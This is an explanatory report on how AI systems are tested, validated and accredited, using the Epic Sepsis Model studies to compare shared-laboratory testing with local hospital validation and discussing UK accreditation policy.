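# Centralised Accredited Testing and Local Validation of AI Systems

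## Who checks an AI system, and what testing, validation and accreditation mean

An organisation that wants to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a hospital, a bank or a public agency, needs evidence that the system does its job. This organisation is called the adopter, and the organisation that builds the system and supplies it to others is called the developer. The adopter can get evidence in two main ways. A shared laboratory, an outside body that tests AI systems for many developers or adopters, can test the system once and issue a report that many buyers rely on. Or each adopter can arrange tests on its own data and in its own workflow, before use and repeatedly afterwards. This is usually called local validation.

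The arrangements can be compared on resources, coverage and accountability. Resources are the money, staff time and data that testing requires, and it matters who has to supply them. Coverage is the share of a system's actual uses, populations, settings and versions for which a test gives evidence. It is hard even to estimate for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, because the model can perform many tasks that its developer did not specify in advance. Accountability concerns who must answer, and to whom, when a system that passed its tests does harm.

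Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early signs such as fever also occur in many other conditions, and each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. One sepsis model in use is the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, from Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records. Every 15 minutes it turns the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis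 Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's count of 731 hospitals using it by August 2025. The hospital has to decide whether to switch the model on and whose evidence to trust.

### The possible checkers

The developer knows the model best but also has the largest interest in a good result. Epic reported that its sepsis model ranked patients well at three sites, with scores of 0.83 to 0.86 on a measure explained below. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for those figures, which is not a document a hospital can inspect. A developer can also report honestly and still measure something other than what the hospital cares about. When University of Michigan researchers tested the first version of the model, they got a worse result than Epic had, yet the researcher quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis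 prediction tool less accurate than claimed* did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and the Michigan team considered a definition based on billing codes too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

A shared laboratory could hold records from many hospitals, run several vendors' models on them under one definition of sepsis, and publish the results side by side. It would be a third-party assessor, meaning a tester or auditor that is neither the developer nor the adopter. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents such assessors as particularly important for firms that lack the skill in house. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that internal auditors may have a conflict of interest, while outside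 auditors may lack critical data and information. A tester's access level is how much of a system it may see, from the system's answers alone to its internals, training records and usage data.

The regulator decides whether a product may go on the market. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, counts software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a medical device, partly because a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. On 30 April 2026 the agency cleared one such product, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. The FDA (2026) determined that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market. The clearance covers use in adults in acute care, and the flag must never be the sole basis for concluding that a patient has sepsis. The older product makes a single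 prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, while the new one monitors adults continuously whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. In the summary that accompanies the clearance letter, the company lists groups for which the device lacks validation, among them children, maternity patients and people who had surgery in the previous 90 minutes. A hospital learns from the clearance that the company may sell the device for the stated use, but not how many false alarms its own wards will get.

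The remaining candidate to check an AI system is the organisation that adopts it. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, advises health organisations to test an AI system on representative data of their own, because a CE mark, which a product needs for sale as a medical device in Europe, does not show that the system will perform well on a particular organisation's patients, equipment and examination protocols. The adopter has the right patients for such a test but may not have the staff to run it.

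### What each word covers

Much of the vocabulary comes from industrial standards. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, gives the basic definitions.

Testing means following a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of a thing. Running the sepsis model on 30,000 past hospital stays and counting its alerts is a test. The count alone is not enough to judge whether the model is adequate.

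ISO/IEC define validation as confirming, through objective evidence, that something is plausible for a specific intended use. The intended use is the task, users, population and setting for which a developer or regulator considers a system fit, so a model can be validated for adults in an emergency department but not for children. In machine learning, validation usually has the narrower meaning of measuring how a model performs on data it has not seen. External validation means testing the model on data from a different place or time than the data it was built on. Local validation means testing by or for one adopter, on that adopter's data and workflow.

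One study can be both local and external validation. Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic model at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, in "silent" mode, meaning that clinicians did not see its scores. This amounted to local validation before use for Tufts, but it is only external validation for a hospital in Ohio, which has to judge how far its patients resemble those in Boston. Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use.

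An audit compares a system, or the organisation around it, with requirements set in advance. For the sepsis model, an auditor might check whether the developer documented its training data and whether the hospital reviews missed cases. Usage varies, and Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. They use "assurance" for a wider and more constructive examination that also covers how people designed and ran the system.

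Certification is a statement by an independent assessor that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. If the developer makes the statement, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. They note that no corresponding term exists for a statement by a user. A hospital that validates a system locally is such a user, and it has a finding for its own use but nothing like a certificate to pass on.

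### From accreditor to laboratory to product

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific activities. It applies to those organisations, not to the AI systems they assess, so calling a sepsis model "accredited" misuses the term.

A laboratory that wants to test sepsis models on hospital records first applies for accreditation. The accreditor examines the laboratory's staff, methods and freedom from conflicts of interest, and accredits it for that kind of testing. The laboratory then runs a particular version of a model on its records and reports the results. A certifier may compare the report with a standard, such as a minimum share of sepsis cases caught, and issue a certificate. The hospital then reads the report or the certificate and decides whether to use the model.

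accreditor → laboratory → product → hospital's decision

Each check supports only a limited claim. The accreditor does not have to examine the sepsis model, and the laboratory may never have seen a record from this hospital. The hospital may also use a different version from the one tested. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had fine-tuned the Epic model on their own past patients before using it, so a central report on the untuned model would have described a version that none of them used.

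ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. An accreditor's authority may come from government, from contracts or simply from acceptance in the market. Kim and colleagues describe standardised training and accreditation for AI auditors as being at an early stage.

### How to read a test result

Tuttle and colleagues examined 31,951 hospital stays, of which 1,049 involved sepsis, and treated a score of 25 or more as an alert. Their published rates imply the following counts, rounded where marked "about".

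| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | about 3,830 | about 4,480 |
| No alert in time | 399 | about 27,070 | about 27,470 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches (650 of 1,049, or 62%). Specificity is the share of non-cases for which it gives no alert (about 27,070 of 30,902, or 87.6%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are right (650 of about 4,480, or 14.5%). A nurse who answers every alert will find roughly six false ones for each true one, despite the fairly high specificity, because stays without sepsis outnumber stays with it by about 29 to 1.

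It follows that PPV depends on how common the condition is, which statisticians call its prevalence:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Across the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, the share of stays with sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed at the Tufts values, PPV would be about 10% at the lowest rate and about 28% at the highest. So even if a laboratory measured sensitivity and specificity perfectly, a hospital would still need its own sepsis rate to work out how many false alarms to expect.

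All three measures depend on the chosen threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the score ranks stays no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. The Tufts figure was 0.86.

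However, that figure depends on which scores are counted. For stays with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset; for the others, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this common method overstates the model's performance, because it uses knowledge of when sepsis occurred and discards false alerts from earlier in the same stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm. When the team tested the same model on the same patients by checking, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. With alerts muted for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do to reduce the burden on staff,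 the AUROC was 0.53.

The last measure, calibration, is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to a hundred patients, about twenty of them should develop the condition. A model can rank patients well without being well calibrated, since halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. The Epic score isn't an absolute probability, and what a given score means in practice varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Epic's suggested starting point of 25 would therefore have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more at Emory.

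### An independent test and a local test

People often confuse whether the tester is independent with whether the test takes place where the system will be used. The term "external validation" adds to the confusion because its definitions differ. Helsedirektoratet defines it as validation by an independent party, whereas the definition given earlier depends on the data. An outside laboratory that reruns the developer's own test set has performed an external validation under the Norwegian definition but not under the earlier one, because the data are not new. A developer that tests its model at a new hospital has performed one under the earlier definition but not under the Norwegian one.

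Both developers and independent parties can take part in central or local testing. Epic's figures from its three sites come from a central test by the developer. Developers can also take part in local tests, and Helsedirektoratet considers it often necessary or appropriate for the supplier to have a role in a hospital's validation. A shared laboratory provides independent central testing. A hospital without statisticians can hire an outside firm to test the model on the hospital's own records, which makes the test both local and independent of the developer.

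How independent that firm is depends on who controls it. ISO/IEC call work first-party if the product's provider does it, second-party if someone with a user's interest in the product does it, and third-party if it is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A firm that acts for the hospital and under its control is still doing second-party work. The same standard gives regulators that protect consumers as an example of organisations representing users' interests. A hired firm may be independent of the developer but still reluctant to tell its client that an expensive purchase was a mistake.

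Independent testing and local testing guard against different errors. An independent tester has less reason to choose the counting method that makes the system look better; at Tufts, one method gave 0.86 and another gave 0.62. But the laboratory's patients may still differ from the hospital's. A local test uses the hospital's own patients, but it can still mislead if the hospital lets the vendor choose the threshold, the definition of sepsis and the unit of counting.

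## Whether a test result from one place holds in another

A hospital that reads a test report from elsewhere has to decide whether the figures will hold for its own patients. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argued that hospitals should stop relying on such reports and test each model themselves.

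### The argument for replacing external validation

The argument begins with external validation, which researchers are supposed to follow with studies of whether the model helps in use, but rarely do. Validation on one or a few outside datasets therefore becomes the final test, and people take a good result as proof that the model is safe and reliable. Researchers also tend to choose those datasets because they are available, rather than because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model.

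The next premise is that data differ between places and change over time. This is especially true of what Youssef and colleagues call operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as the patient's biology. They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how, given how much the patients, care protocols and data collection differ.

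The models change too. After criticism of the first Epic Sepsis Model, Epic announced that it would fine-tune the model to each hospital's patients. Once every hospital runs its own version, there is no single model for an outside test to validate. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output, and two teams may respond differently to the same score.

Youssef and colleagues conclude that an outside test cannot establish that a model is safe or useful, and that hospitals should instead test a model at each site before using it and at intervals afterwards. Their premises support the claim about outside tests well. The claim that local testing should replace them needs more support, because an outside test can be insufficient and still be worth having. The complaint about convenient datasets applies to poor external validation, and a laboratory with records from fifty well-chosen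 hospitals would meet much of it. Fine-tuning is harder for a laboratory to address. The laboratory could apply the vendor's tuning procedure to each hospital in its collection and report how the tuned versions performed, but this would test the procedure and not the copy a given buyer uses.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, start from similar facts and also want local tests, but they would keep external ones too. They argue that nobody can declare a model valid once and for all, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. Good results from tens of varied sites would be reassuring but would not guarantee a good result at the next one. They still want more external validation, spread over many sites, along with a local study before a hospital starts using a model and monitoring afterwards.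 They question the rule at some journals that every new model needs "an external validation", because it may tempt researchers to report a single setting where the model happened to do well.

### What changes from one hospital to the next

A model's AUROC can be lower among patients who are alike, even when nothing is wrong with the model, because such patients are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on data from clinical trials, which often enrol fairly similar patients. The median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to develop the models and 0.64 on the trial data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the trial median to 0.68, so the more uniform patients explained about a third of the drop.

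Patient mix also varies within a hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the revised Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital health system in the north-eastern US. For sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports a similar finding from a single institution, where 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department but only 37.7% did in intensive care. (Some of that gap may reflect patient numbers, since larger samples produce more significant results.) A local result for a whole hospital can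 therefore be wrong for one of its wards.

A shared laboratory could detect this kind of variation if it held records from many types of hospital and reported results by type and by ward. Its results would reveal little about a type of hospital missing from its records, and it matters which type is missing. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to train models that predict deaths in hospital. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but those trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones.

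Prevalence is the easiest difference to quantify. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the PPV is about 47% at a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition (80 true alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients) and about 14% at one where 2% have it (16 true and 98 false).

Sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place, so a buyer that puts its own case rate into the PPV formula instead of running a test may get the wrong answer. When Wong and colleagues set the revised Epic model to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of their four health systems, its specificity was 83% at the University of Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the stays analysed at Michigan and 1.8% at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had combined Michigan's results with its own sepsis rate, it would have expected a PPV of about 6%. The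 actual figure was 20%, higher than Michigan's 13% even though sepsis was rarer.

One likely reason is that hospitals with more sepsis also have sicker patients in general, and sepsis is hard to tell apart from other serious illness. A study of the first Epic model, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, found the same pattern. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

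Differences in measurement and coding are less visible than differences between patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in traits such as age, sex and pain, the AUROC was 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it was 0.52, close to chance. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from clues about how the hospital handled the patient. The labels used to score a model can also be unreliable. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, they all agreed on only 52.

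A laboratory with images from several makes of scanner could run the matching test on hip fractures, and it could apply one definition of a disease to all its records. But it could not know how a particular hospital takes and records its measurements. The revised Epic model, for example, gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan from their analysis, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare. It is also not obvious in advance which changes in measurement will matter. Subasri and colleagues found no resulting shift in the data when two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage. At another hospital, a change in the number of BNP tests, which help to diagnose heart failure, did shift the data, and the model's AUROC fell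 by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

The right alert threshold also varies, both between hospitals and between groups of patients within the same health system. Dutta and colleagues found that at Mass General Brigham, the score that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. A laboratory could publish the sensitivity and PPV at every threshold for every site in its collection, but the choice of threshold depends on how many alerts the nurses on a ward can answer, which only the hospital knows.

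A test on past records cannot show how staff will respond to a model they have not yet used. Their response can also distort later tests, in either direction. If doctors act on a warning and prevent the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions made those predictions less valid over time. A sepsis alert can also seem more accurate than it is, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition of a sepsis case requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. A patient may then meet the definition partly because of the alert, which is counted as correct. A local test after the model goes live includes the staff's response, but cannot easily separate that response from the model's accuracy.

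Drift is change over time at the same site. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, continued to rank patients well while its predicted risks became less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues report on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Yet its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline.

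Some drift is slow and has modest effects. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine* took a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to intensive-care patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Other changes happen within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts per day rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and part of the higher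 rate came from cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group in the wards. Still, nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

A laboratory can measure past drift by running a model on older and newer records, but its report can't cover what happens after publication. A single local test has the same weakness. A hospital that validated the Epic model on its own patients in January 2020 would have been no better prepared for April. This part of Youssef and colleagues' argument supports repeating the test more than it supports running it in any particular place. Hospitals may be able to notice a change before they know patient outcomes. Subasri and colleagues compared incoming data with the training data, without knowing who had died, and detected a shift in April 2020 that was not visible over the pandemic period as a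 whole.

### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis much as federal agencies do. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, according to University of Michigan IHPI, but the researchers measured 0.63.

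Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model found 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group its alerts could have helped most. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

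A later study at the same hospital suggests that location may explain less of this gap than it seems to. Many people think the model worked where Epic built it and failed elsewhere. Bielick and colleagues, for instance, use the case to show how an evaluation on the wrong population can look falsely successful. Michigan was indeed not among the three health organisations whose data Epic had used to develop the model. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), the later study, examined 77,582 stays at Michigan and changed only which of the model's scores it counted.

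| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The highest figure is above anything Epic had claimed, and the lowest is no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient formally met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Part of the fall is because less information exists early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also got worse, but by less, from 0.60 to 0.51.

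Better evidence that the first version performed unevenly across sites came later. Wong and colleagues kept it running in the background at their four health systems while the revised version produced the alerts. The formula, the definition of sepsis and the counting method were the same at every site, but the first version's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A gap that wide is hard to explain except by differences between the sites.

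The revised version did better than the first at all four health systems and at every threshold, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 local patient encounters and then ran it silently on 198,494 new ones. They measured an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's own tests. When the model caught 60% of cases, its PPV was 20%, the top of Epic's range. They did not find the collapse that Kamran and colleagues had seen in scores from before treatment, although the AUROC fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test. So the developer's figures for this version have held fairly well elsewhere.

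It's less clear that local training explains the better results. The model at Tufts had no local tuning, and it scored 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 when Tuttle and colleagues checked its scores hour by hour. The locally trained model at Mass General Brigham scored 0.84, also with each prediction counted separately. Local training could explain the gap between 0.62 and 0.84, but the Tufts team also averaged its results hour by hour through the stay, and the patients were different. None of these studies ran tuned and untuned copies on the same patients, which would settle the matter.

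The model's measured accuracy still depends heavily on the definition of sepsis. On identical patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. There is little evidence that the model helps patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that showed a possible improvement in outcomes, a before-and-after comparison at risk of bias because it used billing codes to identify sepsis.

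### What a single hospital cannot find out

A hospital that gets a poor result from a local test cannot tell from that result alone whether the model is bad or its own patients are unusually difficult. A shared laboratory that found the same model doing badly at thirty sites could tell, and it could warn buyers before each of them paid for its own test. Some failures can be found without a buyer's data. Bielick and colleagues cite a review of 62 published COVID-19 models that judged none of them fit for clinical use, mostly because the training and test data did not match and nobody had tested the models on new patients as they arrived.

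Central testing also allows fair comparisons between products. Dutta and colleagues mention a rival sepsis model, SepsisFinder, with a reported AUROC of 0.95, but sepsis occurred in 9.7% of SepsisFinder's test population and 2.9% of theirs. A hospital choosing between the two products therefore learns very little from comparing their AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.89. It would learn much more if a laboratory ran both on the same records, as the study of 104 cardiovascular models did on a much larger scale. A hospital could in principle run its own comparison, but only of products whose vendors agreed to a trial.

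The third advantage is that testing at many sites shows how much results vary. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of one model for deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result at a new site should fall 95 times in 100, was 0.63 to 0.87, and is more useful to a hospital outside the study. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see fewer than a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many. A laboratory that published such intervals would show buyers how far to trust its average. A narrow interval would make a local test less urgent, but with one this wide, nobody should use the predicted risks without a local check.

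These advantages depend on the laboratory measuring the right thing. If a laboratory had tested the first Epic model in 2018 using Epic's own definition of sepsis, which dated onset from when clinicians intervened, it might well have confirmed Epic's figures and given hundreds of hospitals false confidence.

### Which arrangement the Epic case supports

The people who found the first model's weakness worked at one of the hospitals using it and tested it on that hospital's own records. This seems to support local validation, and Youssef and colleagues use the episode that way. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) drew the opposite lesson in the title of their accompanying editorial, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short: The Importance of External Validation*. Both descriptions fit, because the study was local validation for readers at Michigan and external validation for readers elsewhere.

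The study's timing counts against leaving testing to adopters. It appeared in 2021, three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. If those hospitals had tested the model before switching it on, they had either not found the problem or not made it widely known. A shared laboratory with a duty to publish could have warned them sooner.

Other hospitals, however, could not simply adopt Michigan's figure. The later range of 0.65 to 0.84 means that the same model was nearly useless at ranking patients in one health system and reasonably good at it in another. A hospital where it worked reasonably well would have been wrong to drop it because of Michigan's 0.63. Michigan had independence from the vendor, access to full patient records, and researchers willing to choose their own definition of sepsis, all of which a laboratory would also need. The four-site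 study by Wong and colleagues had these advantages too and covered more health systems. Each system analysed its own patients under a common protocol and kept their data on site.

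## What accreditation says about a tester, and where it exists for AI

A hospital that relies on an outside laboratory needs to know whether the laboratory works as carefully as the Michigan researchers did, but few hospitals can judge that themselves. In fields such as water analysis and the calibration of scales, buyers leave the judgment to an accreditor, usually a single national body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). For AI, most accreditation work so far concerns auditors who check how a company manages its AI, and much less concerns laboratories that test AI systems.

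### What an accreditor examines

Testing laboratories of every kind apply for accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors visit the laboratory, watch staff carry out tests and trace finished reports back to the raw records.

A laboratory that wants accreditation to test sepsis models must define the skills each task needs and show that its staff have them, including knowledge of patient records as well as statistics. It must also identify anything that could bias its results, such as a part-owner that sells sepsis software, and show how it controls the risk.

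The laboratory then has to show that its method suits the purpose. An assessor can ask why the laboratory counts each patient's highest score instead of the hourly scores, a choice that made a large difference at Tufts. But ISO/IEC 17025 does not specify which is right for sepsis. The laboratory may use its own method if it validates it first.

An accredited tester must also estimate the uncertainty of its results. The Tufts sensitivity of 62% comes from 1,049 stays with sepsis, so sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 59% to 65%. Reporting only this range would make the result look more certain than it is, because the choice of counting method can change the result far more than sampling error does.

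Traceable measurement is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory that weighs things can link its scales to the definition of the kilogram through an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a known uncertainty. A diagnostic model would need a reference for the right answer, and often there isn't one, since expert radiologists disagree about which X-rays show pneumonia. ISO/IEC 17025 allows an agreed reference method when measurements can't be traced to a physical unit. A consensus definition of sepsis could serve as that reference, but several are in use, and they give different results for the same model.

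Laboratories also have to compare their results with those of others where they can. Typically an organiser sends every laboratory the same item and scores each result:

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ is the accepted value and $\sigma$ is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 requires action. If the accepted AUROC of a sepsis model were 0.85 and $\sigma$ were 0.02, a laboratory reporting 0.78 would score −3.5 and would have to find out why.

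A laboratory's result might differ from the others' because its patients differ, not because it made a mistake, as the first Epic model's uneven results across four health systems suggest. The organiser would therefore have to send every laboratory the same patient records along with the same model. The comparison would then reveal whether a laboratory miscounted alerts, but not whether its own records resembled those of a real hospital.

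When a laboratory passes, the accreditor publishes the list of tests for which it recognises the laboratory. This list is called the scope, and the accreditation covers nothing outside it.

### Laboratories, product certifiers and management auditors

Accreditors use different standards for different kinds of assessor, and the resulting documents support different claims.

| Standard the assessor must meet | What the assessor does | What its report or certificate states |
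|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Tests an item | This version gave these results under this method |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Compares evidence about a product with set requirements | This product met these requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Audits an organisation's management system | This organisation manages its AI as ISO/IEC 42001 requires |

A product certifier may rely on a laboratory's test report, but the person who decides on the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. Of the two AI standards in the last row, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations that develop or use AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit such organisations.

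An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, not how well its products perform. To obtain one, a company has to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. A company could do all of this and still sell a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases, as long as it had assessed that risk and recorded its reasons for accepting it. The certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a company with a working complaints process is more likely to fix the model, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

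### Whether accreditation has come too early

An accreditor can confirm that a laboratory competently follows a sound method only if somebody knows what a sound method is, and for many properties of AI systems nobody does. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes AI assessment as an open technical and policy challenge. Evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and there is little agreement on the main risks. An accreditor can still check that a laboratory keeps good records and runs its test the same way each time, but the test itself may be bad, and buyers will probably take the accreditor's mark to mean that the results are right.

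The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took a similar view in its 2025 roadmap, which considered certifying the processes that assessors use, such as bias audits, but warned that this could suggest a consensus that does not exist. A certificate is also static, so an assessor might keep using an outdated method to avoid losing it. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. If that is roughly right, certifying the methods in common use today would include some harmful ones.

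One reply is that accreditation can begin with narrow scopes. Face recognition has for years had agreed measures of how often a system matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. The tester knows who is in each picture, so the right answer is not in dispute. An accreditor can recognise a laboratory for that test only. A sepsis laboratory could likewise seek recognition for measuring hour-by-hour accuracy in adults on ordinary wards, under one named definition of sepsis. People could still dispute the definition, but buyers would know which one the laboratory had used.

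This reply works where people know the right answer or can agree on a stand-in for it. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a chatbot gives safe advice, because narrowing the scope does not produce a method for testing that. It also depends on buyers reading the scope, since "accredited laboratory" looks the same in a sales brochure whether the scope covers one test or fifty.

### What the UK chose, and what followed

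The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance firms: process certification, certification or registration of the people who do the work, and accreditation of the firms. It left the certification of AI products out of scope.

The department concluded that certifying people had the most potential in the near term. Firms were struggling to find staff who combined knowledge of machine learning, law and governance, and customers could not tell good assessors from bad ones. Certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. Still, the department thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) explains that professionalisation takes time because it usually involves training or certification, and can also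 include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices.

The department thought the market "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit of the other two routes, process certification and accreditation. Process certification can be slow and expensive. Approval under the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Assurance firms also tend to combine several processes differently for each client, so a certificate for one process would cover only part of the job. Accreditation was difficult because services varied too widely for one set of requirements and there were few standards to accredit firms against. The department considered accredited certification of management systems the most feasible version.

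Accreditation for AI has advanced furthest for the certification of companies' management systems, which gives the least information about how a particular AI system performs. This is understandable, since auditors can adapt their decades of practice with management systems for quality and information security. According to UKAS, by about September 2025 seven certification bodies were close to completing accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more had applied. UKAS was watching its applicants carry out audits in the UK, the US, China and India.

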